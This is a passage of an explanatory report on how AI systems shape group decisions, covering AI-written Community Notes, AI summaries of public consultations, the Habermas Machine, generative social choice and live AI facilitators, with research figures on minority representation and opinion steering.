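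Human note writers could lose motivation as AI notes compete with theirs for raters' time. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* describes a comparison of new writers whose first note fell just above or just below the publication threshold. Those whose notes were published were 5 per cent more likely to write again. The effect is modest, and X's AI writer limits the competition by deleting notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings in June, much less than their share of all notes.

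In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and contributors refine it through ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Contributors can therefore influence a note's wording as well as whether it appears.

### Oligarchy in wikis

Control over publication can also concentrate without AI. Wikis let almost anyone edit a page, but administrators can block users and protect pages from changes. Shaw and Hill tested Michels's iron law of oligarchy on 683 wikis hosted by one company in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014). As a wiki attracted more contributors, it became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more of the work of running the site, and experienced contributors who were not administrators had more of their edits undone.

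Michels had studied political parties whose leaders had salaries and offices to protect. His theory was less likely to hold on wikis, where most administrators are unpaid and a dissatisfied contributor can legally copy the whole site and start again. The study measures averages, though, and some of the undone edits may have been bad. No replication on a similar scale seems to have followed.

Wikipedia itself may be an exception. *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* traced how the site's policy on verifiable sources developed and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy. The paper covers one policy on an unusually large wiki, where disputes attract many more participants than on a small fan site.

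In Grokipedia, the online encyclopedia from Musk's company xAI, an AI system decides on users' suggested edits in place of administrators. Lawfare found the public log of these decisions unreliable. An archive recorded ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved, but the live site later showed nine of them as rejected, although the article appeared to include their contents. A wiki administrator may be just as hard to overrule, but contributors to a wiki can at least check the page history to see which edits survived.

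### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its rules. Under a 2009 policy, described in DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), the company held a vote on any proposed change that drew more than 7,000 substantive comments. The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active users took part.

Turnout in Facebook's governance votes never came close to the required threshold. In the first vote, in April 2009, it was 0.32 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). About three-quarters of voters preferred Facebook's new documents to the old ones, and the company waived the threshold and adopted the new ones.

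In late 2012 Facebook proposed to abolish the votes, in a package that also covered its use of data from Instagram. ABC News' *Facebook Vote Ends, Along With Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reports that 589,141 users, or 88 per cent of those voting, chose to keep the existing rules, and 79,731 supported the change. Turnout was under 0.1 per cent of a billion users. This time Facebook applied the turnout threshold and went ahead despite the result. The company's proposal had also gone ahead after the earlier vote, but with the support of most voters.

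Low turnout suggests that few users cared much about the right to vote, but few may have known about it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice, your vote*, a critique of one of the votes, noted that Facebook notified only the users who had "liked" its governance page, about 2 million people, when a binding result needed 300 million votes. Even if everyone notified had voted, they would have supplied less than 1 per cent of the required number. In terms of the school-budget model, Facebook had made its own proposal the fallback, so users who voted no could not stop it.

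X also keeps control of the rules for Community Notes. Raters decide whether each note is shown, but X decided to admit AI writers and sets their quotas. An AI writer with a net success rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. These limits also apply to X's own AI writer. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, says the company has acted on heavy contributors' requests for features related to AI writers. Such requests give contributors some influence over the rules, but X decides whether to act on them.

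## What do AI summaries leave out?

Most readers of a summary never open the comments behind it, whereas a determined social media user can still scroll to a post that the feed has pushed far down. According to Horton, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the water review into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking its output. If 22 hours was the total staff time, the experts had less than two seconds per response and can have read only a small fraction of them during the check. Officials had to rely on the themes for the rest.

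Choosing what goes into a summary is a way of setting the agenda, even if the summary contains no recommendations. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy) that every act of compression determines what institutions learn.

Individual comments can change the wording of regulations. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) gathered 42.3 million public comments on proposed US regulations and used language models to trace their effects. Agencies adopted wording directly from about 11 per cent of the comments linked to provisions they rewrote, and from 26 per cent of those linked to provisions they added. At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

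### How twelve comments can vanish

Suppose 100 residents answer the town's question about the £2 million, and 12 of them want the same thing, which is for disabled people to be able to get around. Each describes the obstacle she knows best. Four ask for lower kerbs, three for a ramp at the library, two for a wider door at the youth club and two for park gates that a wheelchair user can open. One can't board the bus. The software sorts comments by the service they mention and gives councillors five themes:

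| Theme | Comments | Of which about disabled access |
|---|---|---|
| Roads and pavements | 34 | 4 |
| Youth services | 22 | 2 |
| Library | 18 | 3 |
| Parks | 15 | 2 |
| Buses | 11 | 1 |

Every comment is in a sensible place, but access requests make up at most a sixth of any theme, so a one-line summary of what most people wanted under each theme will omit all 12. If the software had sorted by need instead, access would have ranked fifth with 12 comments, and buses, with only 10, would have dropped off the list. Neither grouping is wrong, but councillors who see only the finished list cannot know there was another.

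### What each step can lose

Software often begins by cutting long replies into separate points or dividing thousands of replies into batches. Cutting can lose conditions. "Mend the roads, but only if you lower the kerbs" becomes two requests, and the first now looks unconditional. Batching can make a minority look like a few stray individuals. If ten of a hundred replies are access requests, each batch of ten will contain about one. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a partial remedy. The tool processes the responses several times, shuffling them each time, and then merges the results, which produces a more diverse set of themes.

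The next step is clustering, which puts similar comments together. The software lost the access requests here because it treated comments about the same service as similar.

Naming the clusters leaves room for judgement. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,260 comments on a US rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits. The models were 93 to 96 per cent accurate at identifying whether a comment supported the rule. But when they named each comment's main argument in their own words, all four gave the same theme for only 1.4 per cent of comments. For 78 per cent, they gave three or four different themes, even though the researchers counted similar labels as one.

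A shop worker objected to a rule requiring shops to display a minimum number of items, partly because fresh food would spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden" and Gemini labelled it "inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but the first might lead an official to exempt small shops and the second to relax the rule for perishables. Giving the models a list of 17 categories written by experts raised full agreement to 30 per cent. Najera and colleagues argue that the list suppresses disagreement without resolving it. That seems right, because a model that has to pick one category can't show that a comment fits two.

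Then someone has to select which themes to keep. In a blind test, the transport department's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that human analysts had identified, or 75 per cent. In live use the figure was 90 per cent, but the reviewers started from the tool's list, which may have made them less likely to notice what was missing. The tool searches separately for "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. This could help a group like the 12 residents, if the tool recognises their comments as one point.

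When the Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation about disability benefits, it checked whether sorting errors changed the ranking of themes. It left out of this check any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question, because small errors can move a rare theme many places and rare themes hardly affect the overall interpretation. With 5,000 responses, this rule could exclude a theme that 249 people had raised.

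The last step is choosing the wording. The transport department's guidance recommends phrases like "a dominant view" over exact percentages because the people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. This is sensible, but a reader can't tell from the phrase whether the other side was a fifth of respondents or half. The wording can also omit the most useful part of a comment. If a resident proposes an exact change to paragraph 4 and the summary mentions only "concerns about flexibility", it leaves out a sentence the official might have copied into the rule.

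### How well models represent minority opinions

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how well AI summaries represent individual opinions. For each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, they collected written opinions from 300 Americans, or 3,000 opinions in total. Five models summarised samples of these. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The researchers trained a small scoring model on these ratings and used it to grade summaries written by 18 models on a scale from 0 to 1.

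The averages across all four qualities were close together:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.622 |
| GPT-5 | 0.617 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.615 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.614 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.594 |
| Grok 4 | 0.594 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (lowest of the 18) | 0.550 |

On the original five-point scale, the top score is about 4 and the bottom one about 3.4.

Every model's summaries represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Across the ten questions, the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions, then compared how well the summaries represented those opinions and the rest. The gap was 0.031 to 0.040 depending on the model, or between a quarter and a third of a point on the five-point scale. When opinions were picked at random instead, the gap was only 0.001.

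The researchers also collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The gap between people who said yes and everyone else was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or about two-thirds of a point, and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives.

The bias is consistent but modest on average. Some gap is reasonable, because a short summary that gave one person in fifty as much space as half the group would misrepresent the group. But an average gap of 0.036 might mean either that summaries cover every minority opinion slightly less well or, worse, that they cover most of them properly and omit a few altogether. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

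In the study's test of input order, which used GPT-5-mini and a Qwen model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, opinions near the top did not consistently fare better or worse than later ones. Even so, the study's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as showing that summaries are sensitive to the order of the contributions.

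AI summaries may cover minority opinions better if the model first identifies how often each opinion occurs. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work in which requiring this step improved coverage in larger models, but less reliably in smaller ones.

### Whose speeches disappear

Order matters much more in summaries of parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. Another model then tried to reconstruct what each speaker had said from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with her speech. A speaker scored low if the summary ignored her or credited her argument to someone else.

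They compared summaries written in one pass with "hierarchical" ones. In the fullest hierarchical version, the model first summarises each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarises all the positions together, all the arguments together and so on, and finally combines these into one text. The scores below follow from the curves that the researchers fitted to their results. (Even a faithful summary scores well below 1. A simple invented one scored 0.77.)

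| Model | One pass: first, middle and last speaker | Hierarchical: first, middle and last speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

When summarising in one pass, Claude Sonnet 4 represented the opening speaker more than twice as well as a middle speaker. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured the end of the debate and left out many of the middle speakers entirely. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference.

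The hierarchical method made the scores more even for every model, but not always by helping the speakers who had scored lower. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the middle speaker's score rose by 0.03 while the first speaker's fell by 0.09. GPT-5 had little order bias even without the method, so the problem may largely disappear in better models.

The results are compatible with those of Zhu and colleagues because the studies counted different things as a loss. Many people who answer a question about tipping make the same point, so if a model skips a comment in the middle, another comment will probably cover it. Speeches in parliament overlap less, and the scoring required the summary to credit the right speaker.

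The hierarchical method did not remove the differences by language and party. Speakers of languages with less text online tended to score lower, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translations themselves may have lost some of the meaning, and the scoring method is less reliable for these languages. Left-of-centre parties scored higher in the Claude models' summaries, and in Phi-4's once the hierarchical method had reduced its order bias. This was mainly because the summaries included more of their speeches, and there was little sign that they misstated what other parties had said. The models might favour the left, or left-wing speeches in those debates might have been easier to condense. The comparison adjusted for when people spoke but can't separate these explanations.

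### Meaning that is not in the transcript

A summary can include every argument and still mislead if the group has worked together for years. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, draw on two studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long discussions. The editors used six kinds of information. The arguments, the rules people cited and the participants appeared on the page. The editors had to supply the other three from what they already knew about how the community applies those rules in practice, about the participants' experience and relationships, and about the subject.

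Suppose a councillor in the town says that the youth services package "looks like 2019 again". Her colleagues remember a project that ran out of money halfway through and understand that she opposes the package. A model with only the transcript might record a neutral remark about the past, so the summary would show more agreement than there was. Cho and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, in which a group acts on a decision that has less support than it appears to have. They propose a design for such tools but do not measure how often the problem occurs.

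Supplying the missing context also has a drawback. If the software is told that colleagues usually defer to a particular member, it can explain why her comment ended the discussion, but it might start giving her comments more space.

### Would people do better?

Human analysts also miss points, partly because they often build their list of themes from a sample of responses. The transport department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200. If one response in a hundred raises a point, a random sample of 100 will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 200 will miss it 13 per cent of the time. The department's tool avoids this sampling error because it processes every response.

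AI seems to sort responses into agreed themes about as well as people do, though some of the comparisons are biased in its favor. In the disability benefits test, Consult's labels matched a reviewer's with an F1 score of 0.816, while two reviewers matched each other with a score of only 0.710. But the reviewers were correcting Consult's labels rather than labeling from scratch, so their labels would tend to be closer to Consult's than to each other's. For example, if one reviewer adds a theme to a response and another adds a different theme, each one's labels differ from Consult's by one change and from the other reviewer's by two.

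In the Department for Transport's blind tests, analysts labelled the responses without seeing the tool's labels, so they could not anchor on them. The tool scored 0.75 in these tests, compared with 0.93 when reviewers edited its output. The two kinds of test covered different sets of questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole difference. On the questions where the department could also compare people with each other, the tool generally agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves, or better.

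Consult left out points far more often than it invented them. Reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. They also marked 4.5 per cent of responses as making a real point that no theme on the list covered. The evaluators took this low figure as a sign that the list had no major gaps, which is reasonable for common themes, but it still amounts to roughly 3,200 of the 70,738 responses in that part of the test.

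These evaluations tested themes and labels but did not compare how well human and AI summaries covered minority opinions. Zhu and colleagues had no human summaries for comparison, so a human clerk might have left out as much or more. The models in their study and in the parliamentary one date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may omit less. But better models won't settle how to name themes, because the disagreements that Najera and colleagues found in 2026 were often between reasonable readings of the same comment.

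### From an omission to a decision

None of this research shows how often a biased summary has changed an actual decision. The closest evidence is about individual readers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on publicly debated topics. Those who also saw an AI summary moved towards its position, in both their attitudes and the policies they supported, compared with those who saw no summary. But the researchers had slanted the summaries on purpose, and the participants had no decision to make together. An official who has worked on a policy for years may also be harder to persuade.

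She may also hear about a missing point another way. A bus company whose objection is missing from the summary can phone the council, and a councillor who uses a wheelchair would notice the kerbs without reading any comments. An omission is most likely to change the result when the point could reach the people deciding only through the summary. That was probably true for most of the 12 residents, who answered a consultation because they had no one at the council to call.

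## Who shapes a common position that an AI drafts?

Unlike a summary of what people said, which is written for officials, a draft common position gives the group words to adopt. The best-tested drafting system is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who in their account proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Participants, usually in groups of five, never speak to one another. Each writes privately to the machine, which sends back statements that the whole group might endorse.

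### One round, step by step

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a round that takes about 15 minutes and begins with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants had no say in choosing the question. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and vetted these down to about 5,500.

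Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), objects that when an AI and its designers choose the questions, they set the agenda. One sample question asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" taxes on corporations, which can imply that these taxes have already risen a lot. He concedes that choosing questions isn't strictly part of the AI system, and that a group could bring its own.

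Each member then has five minutes to write an opinion. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the group's opinions, and a smaller model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the statements. The machine treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election and keeps the winning statement.

It counts the ballots by the Schulze method, which compares statements in pairs. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method in effect sets aside the narrowest ones until it finds a winner.

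According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), the machine writes 64 drafts in four sets and shows the members only the winner of each set. The members rank these four drafts, and the voting method that chose them also picks the overall winner. Each member then writes a private critique of that winner, the machine produces revised statements, and the members rank those too. Finally, they say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

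| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers, with a language model |
| Writing opinions | Members |
| Drafting candidate statements | Machine |
| Predicting rankings and choosing finalists | Machine |
| Ranking the finalists | Members |
| Writing critiques | Members |
| Drafting and selecting revisions | Machine |
| Ranking the revisions and making the final choice | Members |

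The critiques give members influence over the wording. In one experiment, 245 people ranked revisions higher when the machine had read their critiques than when it had not. But members can vote only on statements that the machine has already selected. When it predicts their votes, the machine acts as a limited stand-in for them, an idea that *Habermolt* (2026) takes much further.

### What the experiments found

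The research involved 5,734 people in the UK across several experiments. The comparison with human mediators used 439 of them, in 75 groups of about six. After some training, one randomly chosen person in each group wrote statements for the others and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

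The machine's advantage over the human mediators was modest, and those mediators were amateurs. Neither had critiques to work from in this experiment. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

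The machine also steered opinion toward agreement. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides of a question, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60. Groups scored about eight points higher on average after using the machine. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

Another 372 people rated one another's opinions but saw no group statements. Their level of agreement did not change, which suggests that the mediation influenced people more than exposure to other views did. Human drafts may have a similar effect, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement.

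When group members disagreed at the start, the initial majority grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 per cent.

In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards a position and how many members moved to it, but their estimate was positive and imprecise, so a modest link remains possible. Every group used the machine, so the results can't show how opinion would have moved without it.

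### How much weight the minority got

To see whose views went into the statements, Tessler and colleagues represented the meaning of each opinion and statement as numbers, and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They estimated how much weight each side's opinions carried in the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and the weight of their opinions rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 after the critiques.

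On a line where the majority's average opinion is at 1 and the minority's is at 0, the statement would move from 0.71 to 0.64, probably because the first statement suits the majority and so gives the minority more to criticise.

This is good evidence that the machine did not simply write for the majority. But it is an average, and Chooi and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. A statement's position on a line also reveals little about its details. The statement could move towards the minority in tone and still omit the one condition that minority members cared about.

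### Two drafts that would both pass

Suppose a panel of five residents must advise the town on how to spend its £2 million, and all five would approve any plan that gives at least £800,000 each to roads and youth services. Draft A gives youth services £1.2 million and roads £800,000. Draft B swaps the amounts. Either draft would pass unanimously on its own, but three residents prefer B, so B would win by three votes to two if both were on the ballot.

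If the mediator offers only A, the panel approves it unanimously even though most members prefer the other plan, and £400,000 goes to a different service as a result. As in any take-it-or-leave-it vote, a yes shows only that the draft is acceptable. A vaguer draft, such as "We want good roads and proper support for young people", would also pass, but it would hide the choice and leave an official to decide the sums.

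The Habermas Machine offers some protection, because members rank four drafts and the simulated elections are designed to pick what a majority prefers. If the predictions are accurate, a single B among 16 candidates will beat 15 versions of A. But B can win only if the machine writes it, and if each draft has a one in a hundred chance of being a B, about 53 per cent of rounds will have no B among their 64 drafts.

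The machine's makers acknowledge this gap in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They write that the machine had no special mechanism to produce a diverse set of candidates. It only avoided proposing the same one twice.

The Schulze method has a drawback too. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the method selects it. They would rather give every group a veto in proportion to its size. Under their rule, 30 per cent of members can block a draft if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible drafts to it, weighting each draft by how often the model would write it. The minority could then easily block the insult.

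However, this rule makes the model's drafting habits more important. Suppose two members of a five-person panel prefer A and three prefer B, and the model writes A 95 per cent of the time and B the other 5 per cent. The two who prefer A are 40 per cent of the panel, so they can block B if they prefer more than 60 per cent of drafts to it. They prefer 95 per cent of drafts to B, so they can block it. The other three could block A only if more than 40 per cent of drafts were B, so A wins. If the model wrote both equally often, B would win. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that members must find the mix of drafts broadly acceptable. One option they suggest is to have the model write from the perspectives of randomly chosen members.

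Groups can also vote on several finished drafts themselves. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which AI and human experts helped prepare a set of joint statements. In the final vote, all participants rated and ranked the statements, and no AI took part in the count. In the town's case, a vote like this would reveal the preference for B, if the earlier steps had not eliminated B.

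### Agreement without argument

Palomo Hernández's deeper objection is that the machine looks for wording people will support but does nothing to improve their reasons. In a deliberation, people are supposed to justify their views to one another and sometimes change them. Here they write opinions and judge statements alone, while the machine does everything in between. He also argues that the machine can't end a discussion by finding the two sides irreconcilable, because its purpose is to produce an agreement.

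He thinks the designers misread Habermas, who held that people who argue must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that another critic, Volpe, makes much the same point.

Parts of this criticism go too far. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, but he bases this on a 2022 predecessor that added up predicted levels of agreement, while the 2024 version counts rankings. A group statement can also record a disagreement, and members who dislike all the drafts can rate them low. Still, the experiments give the main objection some support. People's views moved closer together after they read drafts that a machine had selected for likely endorsement, but not after they read one another's opinions. The drafts also contained arguments, which may have persuaded members, but the study can't separate the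 effect of good reasons from that of agreeable wording.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the machine removes contact between members. He argues that friction between people helps them understand the values behind a disagreement, and that the study did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another more. He also worries that people who regard the machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

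The loss of contact also affects agenda power. If the five residents were in one room, the three who prefer B would probably discover within minutes that they agree, and could propose B themselves. When they write separate critiques, only the machine can detect that three people want the same change, and they have to rely on it to put that change into a draft.

### The makers' answer

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues answer some of these criticisms. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma, that mass participation, equal influence and careful deliberation are hard to achieve together. They argue that AI mediation could ease this conflict, but the paper mostly proposes designs and reports no new experiment.

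The authors accept that they tested only small groups and that a statement written for thousands of people might be short and bland. They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the ten tables in each cluster, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to find. But a minority view spread thinly across the tables could disappear in the first layer, as it can when software summarises replies in batches.

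Equal influence depends on each part of the machine. The voting rule can treat everyone alike and still produce an unfair result if the predictions are less accurate for some members, such as those who write in non-standard English. The paper proposes showing members the machine's predictions so they can correct them. This is a sensible safeguard, although members could correct predictions only about the drafts they see.

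They concede that the machine does not check facts, so ill-informed opinions can produce an ill-informed statement. They suggest adding expert evidence or an AI assistant that answers members' questions, but they warn that such an assistant could lead people to a predetermined conclusion.

They accept Sætra's point that members lose the chance to build trust, but say it is an open question whether a good proposal requires that trust. Writing in private also lets people say what they think without worrying about how others will react. In surveys after the original experiments, participants mostly felt that they had affected the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers are reassuring about coercion but are much weaker evidence about steering, because a panel that had unanimously approved A might give the same answers.

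The authors also stress that the machine's statements are proposals that people can criticise, amend or reject. This limits the machine's formal authority, but the panel could also have rejected A.

### A slate instead of a single statement

A group can avoid some of these problems by not asking for a single common position. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that produces a short list of statements, each representing a different part of the group. The list comes with a mathematical guarantee of proportional representation.

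Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people, and the method matches 20 people to each. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, is that there is no group of 20 or more people who would all give some other statement at least a certain rating, say 5 out of 6, while each rates their own matched statement below that level. The other statement can be any that someone could write, not just one from a list. In general, with n people and k statements, the guarantee protects groups of at least n/k members.

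The method builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for the statement that 20 people can all rate as highly as possible, adds it to the slate, matches those 20 people to it and sets them aside. Then it repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 20 people would all have rated some missing statement at 5 or more, but each ended up with a statement they rate below 5. When the method set aside the first of them, all 20 were still available, so it could have picked the missing statement and given 20 people a rating of at least 5. The method always picks the best statement by that measure, so everyone it set aside at that step, including the first of the 20, must have rated the chosen statement at least 5. This contradicts the assumption that that person rates their statement below 5.

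The guarantee ensures only that at least one member of such a group gets a statement she rates that highly. It assumes that the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can always find the best possible statement for a given number of people. The basic version also requires the model to process everyone's views at once. For larger populations, Fish and colleagues show that random samples can be enough, with a small chance of failure, if people's opinions follow reasonably simple patterns.

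A revised version of the paper reports a test from August 2024. The researchers asked 100 US residents for their views on abortion and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, which is useful but far from perfect. A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 people, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

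For comparison, 78 people gave those ratings when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to write five representative statements, so most of the success came from offering five statements and matching people to the best fit. The new method did look more proportional. In a search for neglected groups, the largest group whose members would all have been better served by a statement on the other slate had five people under the new method and nine under the simple version. Both groups are well below 20 people, but the search covered only the ten statements on the two slates.

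*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that doesn't require a perfect model. The guarantee declines gradually as the model's errors grow, so a neglected group has to be larger, or more dissatisfied, before it is protected. The paper also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements.

The second change matters to small groups, such as the 12 of the 100 respondents in the earlier example who wanted better disabled access. If the town allows five statements, a group needs 20 people to be protected, and the town would have to allow nine before these 12 qualified. With a limit of 100 words instead, they would be entitled to 12 words, enough for "Lower the kerbs and make public buildings accessible to disabled people." Whoever sets the word limit still decides how much a group of that size can say.

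Fish and colleagues also propose a check that does not depend on trusting the model. Participants would vote on statements written by other participants as well as on the slate, and the group would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a neglected subgroup. This could catch an omission only if a participant had put it into words, so it would miss a compromise that nobody had thought of.

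A slate shows councillors where residents disagree, which a single agreed statement can hide. But the councillors still have to turn five statements, some of which contradict each other, into one budget, and whoever drafts that budget can again choose between an A and a B that would both pass.

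## Do live AI facilitators change what groups decide?

Unlike the Habermas Machine, a live facilitator posts messages in a conversation among the group's members. The members can make proposals to each other directly, which may give the software less influence. The most direct experiment suggests that live facilitators can change how a group allocates its money, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks.

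### Dividing $7,200 among nine charities

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people discuss how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities for causes such as orphans' housing, ocean pollution and women's rights. Participants chatted by text in groups of three. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members divided the money privately, talked for five minutes, then divided it again, and the average of their final answers became the group's decision. They didn't have to agree, but they knew that groups with closer agreement would have more weight in the payout.

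The first study, with 204 people, compared three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini), each with the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with no facilitator. In one style, Gemini summarised what people had said. In the other, which the researchers call "principles-based", it watched for problems such as hasty agreement or one person dominating, and usually responded with a question. The instructions for both styles told Gemini not to introduce its own ideas. Every group tried all three conditions in random order.

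| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score (0–100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
| Members' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in members' number of messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

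The differences in agreement are small enough to be due to chance. Facilitators had little room to help, since the median group without one ended with a perfect score. The facilitators didn't make participation more equal either. The principles-based facilitator detected uneven participation 277 times and invited a quieter member to speak in 251 of those cases, but the inequality hardly changed.

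Groups did divide the money differently when they had an AI facilitator. They gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Charities received a third of the money in their round on average, so the larger drop is about a sixth of a typical share. In the town's £2 million budget, a 5.5-point shift would be £110,000. An organiser who measured only how well groups agreed would have missed this change in allocation.

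Participants still preferred the rounds with a facilitator. Many wrote that it had included everyone, which Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion" because participation was no more equal. They also conclude that people trusted the process more when a facilitator was present. Participants' ratings after each round don't support this very well. People felt about equally heard in all three conditions, and average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 in each. Any illusion of inclusion appeared only in the reasons people gave for their preference.

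In the first study, people liked the two most talkative models best. Gemini wrote 82 per cent of all the words in its conversations and GPT-5 mini wrote 85 per cent, while Claude Haiku, the least popular, wrote 65 per cent.

### How a repeated number can become an anchor

Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts to see how the facilitators might have changed how the money was split. They found that facilitators often restated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. They suggest that restating an outlying proposal makes it more prominent and respectable, so it becomes an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

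Suppose two of the town's councillors want to give the library 30 per cent of the money and the third wants to give it nothing. Left alone, the third might go along with 30. But if a facilitator writes "We have two proposals, 30 per cent and zero. Is there a midpoint?", then 15 looks like the fair answer. The facilitator has turned one person's stray suggestion into one of two official options without adding an opinion of its own.

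Something similar happened in one of the published conversations, which Gemini facilitated. The group was deciding on a split between two animal charities and one for orphans. One member had given the orphans 20 per cent. Another had given them nothing but said this could change. Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was room for the orphans. Nine seconds later the first member offered to drop them. Gemini then formally proposed a split of 50, 50 and zero, while inviting anyone to argue for a "smaller symbolic percentage", and everybody accepted the split. All three members had preferred the animal charities from the start, so they might have agreed on the same split without Gemini.

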